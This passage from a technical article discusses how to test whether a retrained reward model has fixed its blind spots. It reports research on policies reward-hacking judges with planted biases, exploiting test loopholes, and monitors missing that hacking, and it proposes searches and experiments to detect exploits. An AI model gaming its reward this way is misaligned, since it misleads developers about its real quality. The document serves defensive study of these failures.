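Developers also test critics on preference pairs held out of the training data. A blind spot that covers 0.1% of outputs would involve only about two pairs in a test set of 1,000. Closing it would change the accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, while the sampling error is more than a point. Unsurprisingly, then, the two critics of Baldo and colleagues had nearly equal accuracies.

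Accuracy also counts errors that do no harm. If a critic ranks two poor answers in the wrong order but scores both below the policy's average, training discourages both anyway. Shang and colleagues prove that some errors even help. A policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer it already writes often, and a critic that underrates this answer steers the policy away from it.

*RewardBench 2* is a widely used public test of this kind. Each of its 1,865 prompts comes with several responses, usually one good and three bad, and a critic normally has to score the good one highest. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), who built the test, also used 113 critics to choose the best of 16 responses on other tasks, and the critics' benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. But choosing among 16 responses puts little pressure on a critic, because it can make any response at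 most 16 times as likely as it was before.

The benchmark predicted much less about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies on 17 of the critics. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but critics scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring critics often failed to improve the policy because their model lineage or training prompts differed from the policy's. This seems to conflict with the advice to build the critic and the policy on different models so that they share fewer mistakes. But Malik and colleagues measured the policies' performance and did not look for exploits, so it could be right both to match lineages for performance and to use different models to reduce shared mistakes.

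In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judge models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. They used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average performance on other tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues think the difference lies in the judges' reasons. In their example, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a user upset about a failed presentation, but only because the reply contains a bulleted list. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write lists. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-14B did so for 40%. Further training that rewarded only correct verdicts raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but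 it also raised its share of unsound reasons to 46.9%, which a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed.

| Study | Score | Outcome | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malik and colleagues | *RewardBench 2* | Best-of-16 results | 0.87 |
| Shang and colleagues | Accuracy on examples from the policy's training set | Gain in gold score from reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
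| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy on three benchmarks | Policy's average performance after training | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Lai and colleagues | Correct verdicts with sound reasons | Policy's average performance after training | 0.92 to 0.96 |

The result in the last row is promising but is based on a small number of judges, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained to give sound reasons. Gemini 3 Pro both supplied the reference reasons and decided which of the judges' reasons matched them. The method also cannot be used on an ordinary preference model, which outputs a score without reasons.

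In tests with 13 critics and four language models, Shang and colleagues tried counting a wrong ranking only when the worse answer scored above the policy's average. This usually predicted the gain better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. *RewardBench 2* predicted the gain less well than examples from the policy's own training set did. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly reports that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily lead to a better chatbot, and that a critic's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. Training with a 7-billion-parameter critic mainly made the policy's answers longer, while their length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter critic.

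### Training a fresh policy

The most direct test is to train a policy against the new critic and examine its outputs. The policy should start from the model from before reinforcement learning and use the same prompts and number of responses per prompt as the old run. Any KL penalty should be no stronger than before, and the run should last at least as long. If the developer plans to continue training a policy that has already been through reinforcement learning, that policy needs its own test, because it may find a familiar kind of flaw sooner.

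The length of a test matters because a policy can train for a long time before it exploits a flaw. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge and made eight training runs. In each run, the judge gave an extra half point for one feature, such as certain words, self-praise or a blessing. Six of the policies began to exploit the bias, at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478, and the other two never did. A test of 200 steps would have missed five of the eight biases.

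The policy tended to exploit a bias later when the rewarded feature was less common in good answers than in bad ones. When a feature often appears in good answers, ordinary training already makes it more frequent, and the policy soon learns to exploit the points the feature earns by itself.

Whoever reads the outputs can also miss an exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues tried two monitors that examined the model's responses one step at a time, and both missed the hacking in three of the six runs. An AI agent that could compare early outputs with late ones detected it in all six. Developers should therefore keep outputs from the whole run and compare them over time.

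One run is not enough, because chance affects when hacking starts. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did 325 training runs on programming tasks whose automatic tests had a known loophole. They recorded the step at which at least half of a policy's programs used the loophole. They ran each of eight set-ups ten times, changing only the random seed. When they split each set of ten runs into two groups of five, the groups' median steps differed by 24% on average.

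How dangerous a loophole looks also depends on the training set-up. Deng and colleagues nearly doubled the time before hacking took over by changing only the schedule of the training problems, so a run without hacking on one schedule is weak evidence about another. Sampling more responses per problem made hacking take over sooner. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, predicted the median step at which hacking took over to within about 11%, which could save many full-size runs. But it requires examples of the hack and a detector that recognises it, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has seen.

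### Searching with knowledge of the repair

Ordinary training may never reach a flaw that a deliberate search would find. The people or models doing the search should know exactly what the developers changed, including the new training pairs, and be able to query the new critic as they go. They can start with each old exploit and vary its surface details while keeping whatever made it bad, for example by opening replies with "Nice" instead of "Okay". They should also look for overcorrection, which may explain the curt replies that Baldo and colleagues saw after retraining.

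A search for exploits must adapt to the repaired critic. If Tseng and colleagues had only replayed old attacks against their hardened Go program, its defence would have looked nearly complete.

An empty result means more if the search would have found a flaw had there been one. Developers can test the search by planting flaws in a copy of the critic, as Wang, Hao and colleagues did with their judge. If the search misses four out of ten planted flaws, finding nothing in the real critic is weak evidence that it has no flaws. The evidence is stronger if the search finds all ten, although real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

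### Making two critics disagree

*Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) describes a method for finding out which of two evaluators is wrong, using few human judgements. The method holds one evaluator's score fixed, drives the other's as high and as low as possible, and shows people the two results.

Their simplest example compares two models of the contrast between a bright square and its darker background. One model takes contrast to be the difference in brightness, and the other divides that difference by the brightness of the background. A square of brightness 30 on a background of 10 and a square of 100 on a background of 80 both have a difference of 20, so the first model gives them equal contrast. The second gives them contrasts of 2 and 0.25. If people see a clear difference in contrast between the two pictures, the first model is wrong.

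For photographs, the search needs a computer. Let G₁ and G₂ be the directions in which small changes to the image raise the two scores fastest. The search moves the image in the direction

G₂ − [ (G₂ · G₁) / (G₁ · G₁) ] · G₁,

which is G₂ without the part that would change the first score. After each step, a small correction restores the first score exactly. Repeating this gives the best and worst images, according to the second evaluator, that the first evaluator scores equally.

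Wang and Simoncelli compared two measures of image quality, mean squared error and a newer index called SSIM. Five people judged 200 pairs of images. At moderate and high levels of distortion, they could tell apart images with equal squared error much more easily than images with equal SSIM, so SSIM was the better measure. But some images with the same SSIM still visibly differed in quality.

The same method can compare an old critic with a new one. Suppose the old critic gives two replies a 7, and the new one gives them a 9 and a 3. If people clearly prefer the reply with the 9, the new critic has learned a real difference that the old one missed. If they prefer the reply with the 3, the new critic has made a mistake that the old one didn't. The developer then swaps the critics' roles and repeats the search. A reply that people find bad but only the new critic scores high belongs to New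 ∖ Old, the part of the blind spot that the repair opened.

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts as an image can, but the developer can choose from a large pool of texts instead. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) did this for image classifiers, selecting the unlabelled images on which they disagreed most. Using replies from policies trained on both critics would also ensure that some policy actually wrote every reply in the pool.

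Like an ensemble, this method misses errors that both critics share. The search can also get stuck before it finds the most revealing examples. Wang and Simoncelli therefore warn that the result may mean nothing when people see no difference, but that a visible difference counts against the evaluator even if the search was poor.

### Estimating what the searches missed

If two searches have each found some exploits, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked. Software engineers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults inspectors had missed, according to *capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

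Suppose one search finds 20 exploits and another finds 15, with 5 in common. A third of the second search's exploits were already on the first list, which suggests that the first search had found a third of them all. The estimate is

20 × 15 / 5 = 60.

The two searches found 30 different exploits between them, so about 30 remain.

This assumes that every exploit is equally easy to find, a condition that *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) states. But some exploits are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 10 easy ones, which the two searches find with probabilities of 80% and 60%, and 540 hard ones, which they find with probabilities of 2.2% and 1.7%. On average, the searches would again find 20 and 15, with 5 in common. The estimate would still be 60, but the true number is 550. Most of the overlap comes from the easy exploits, which makes the lists look more complete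 than they are.

Software inspection has had this problem. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that capture-recapture underestimates the remaining faults because software doesn't fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no version of the method accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. An estimate from two searches for exploits is unlikely to be more accurate.

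The estimate can also be too high. If one search looks only for flattery and the other only for padding, their findings will barely overlap, even if few exploits exist. The estimate also depends on whether "Okay" and "Nice" count as one exploit or two. It covers only exploits that searches of the same kind could find, and *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this limit for a related estimate. The estimate is therefore a good reason to keep looking when it is large, but a poor reason to stop when it is small.

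Waiting until new exploits stop turning up is no safer. *STADS* (2018), a study of automated software testing, warns that the time since the last discovery is a very unreliable guide to the time until the next one. It proposes estimating the probability that the next test will reveal something new.

### An experiment to separate relocation from chance

By the same arithmetic, two searches can produce different lists of exploits even if the blind spots haven't moved. Baldo and colleagues compiled lists of 20 and 15 habits, with about six in common. If one unchanged critic had 50 equally discoverable exploits, and two searches found 20 and 15 of them, the lists would share six on average (20 × 15 / 50). Baldo and colleagues might therefore have seen the same overlap if retraining had changed nothing.

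An experiment could separate the two explanations as follows:

1. Train ten fresh policies on the old critic and ten on the new one, with the same set-up and different random seeds. Add no penalties during training, since they would alter which exploits appear.
2. List the exploits in each run by the same procedure. Whoever compiles the lists should read equally many outputs from each run and not know which critic it used.
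3. For every pair of runs, divide the number of exploits on both lists by the number on either. Compare the average for pairs that share a critic with the average for pairs that don't.
4. Score every exploit with both critics, relative to each critic's own average.
5. Have people rate random outputs from several points in each run, again without knowing the critic.

Suppose two runs on the same critic share 35% of their exploits. If two runs on different critics share 34%, changing the critic made no visible difference, but if they share only 10%, it did. To check whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers can shuffle the labels "old" and "new" among the runs and recalculate it. With three runs per critic, even a perfect separation would arise by chance one time in ten. With four, it would arise one time in 35, so four runs per critic is about the minimum.

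The cross-scores then show whether the repair created new blind spots. If the old critic also overrates the exploits from the new runs, it already had those blind spots, and only the policy's behaviour has changed. If the old critic scores them low, the repair introduced them.

A third set of runs, using a critic retrained on only the old data with a new random seed, would make the result easier to interpret. Any retraining shifts some errors, as happened with the control predictors for molecules, and this comparison would show how much of the shift came from the repair.

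Human raters have to measure the harm, because a judge model may share the critics' mistakes. They should rate single outputs and also read batches of them, to catch habits that are harmful only when repeated. They could then tell whether the blind spots moved and do as much harm as before, moved and do less harm, or stayed where they were.

The training is affordable for small models. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU-hours for 325 runs, an average of 28 each, so 30 similar runs would take about 830. The human ratings would probably be harder to pay for.

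### Claims that no test can support

Even this experiment could not prove that the blind spots were removed. If all ten policies trained on the new critic stayed free of exploits, the chance of an exploit in the next run could still be as high as 26%, by the same reasoning as for the 3,000 outputs. That figure applies only to runs of the same kind. A stronger policy, a longer run or new prompts could lead to outputs that none of the ten produced.

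Human raters' mistakes also limit what these tests can show. If raters accept an answer with a fabricated citation, every test that relies on their ratings will count that answer as good, and so will a critic trained on their choices. Checking the citation would reveal the error, but more runs would not.

Only a theorem can give a guarantee for all policies, and learned critics rarely meet the conditions of existing theorems. A developer can establish something narrower, for example that ten fresh policies trained for twice the planned number of steps showed no loss that raters could detect. That may be enough to justify the new critic for a product that will use the same model, prompts and amount of training. If any of these changes, the developer has to run the test again.
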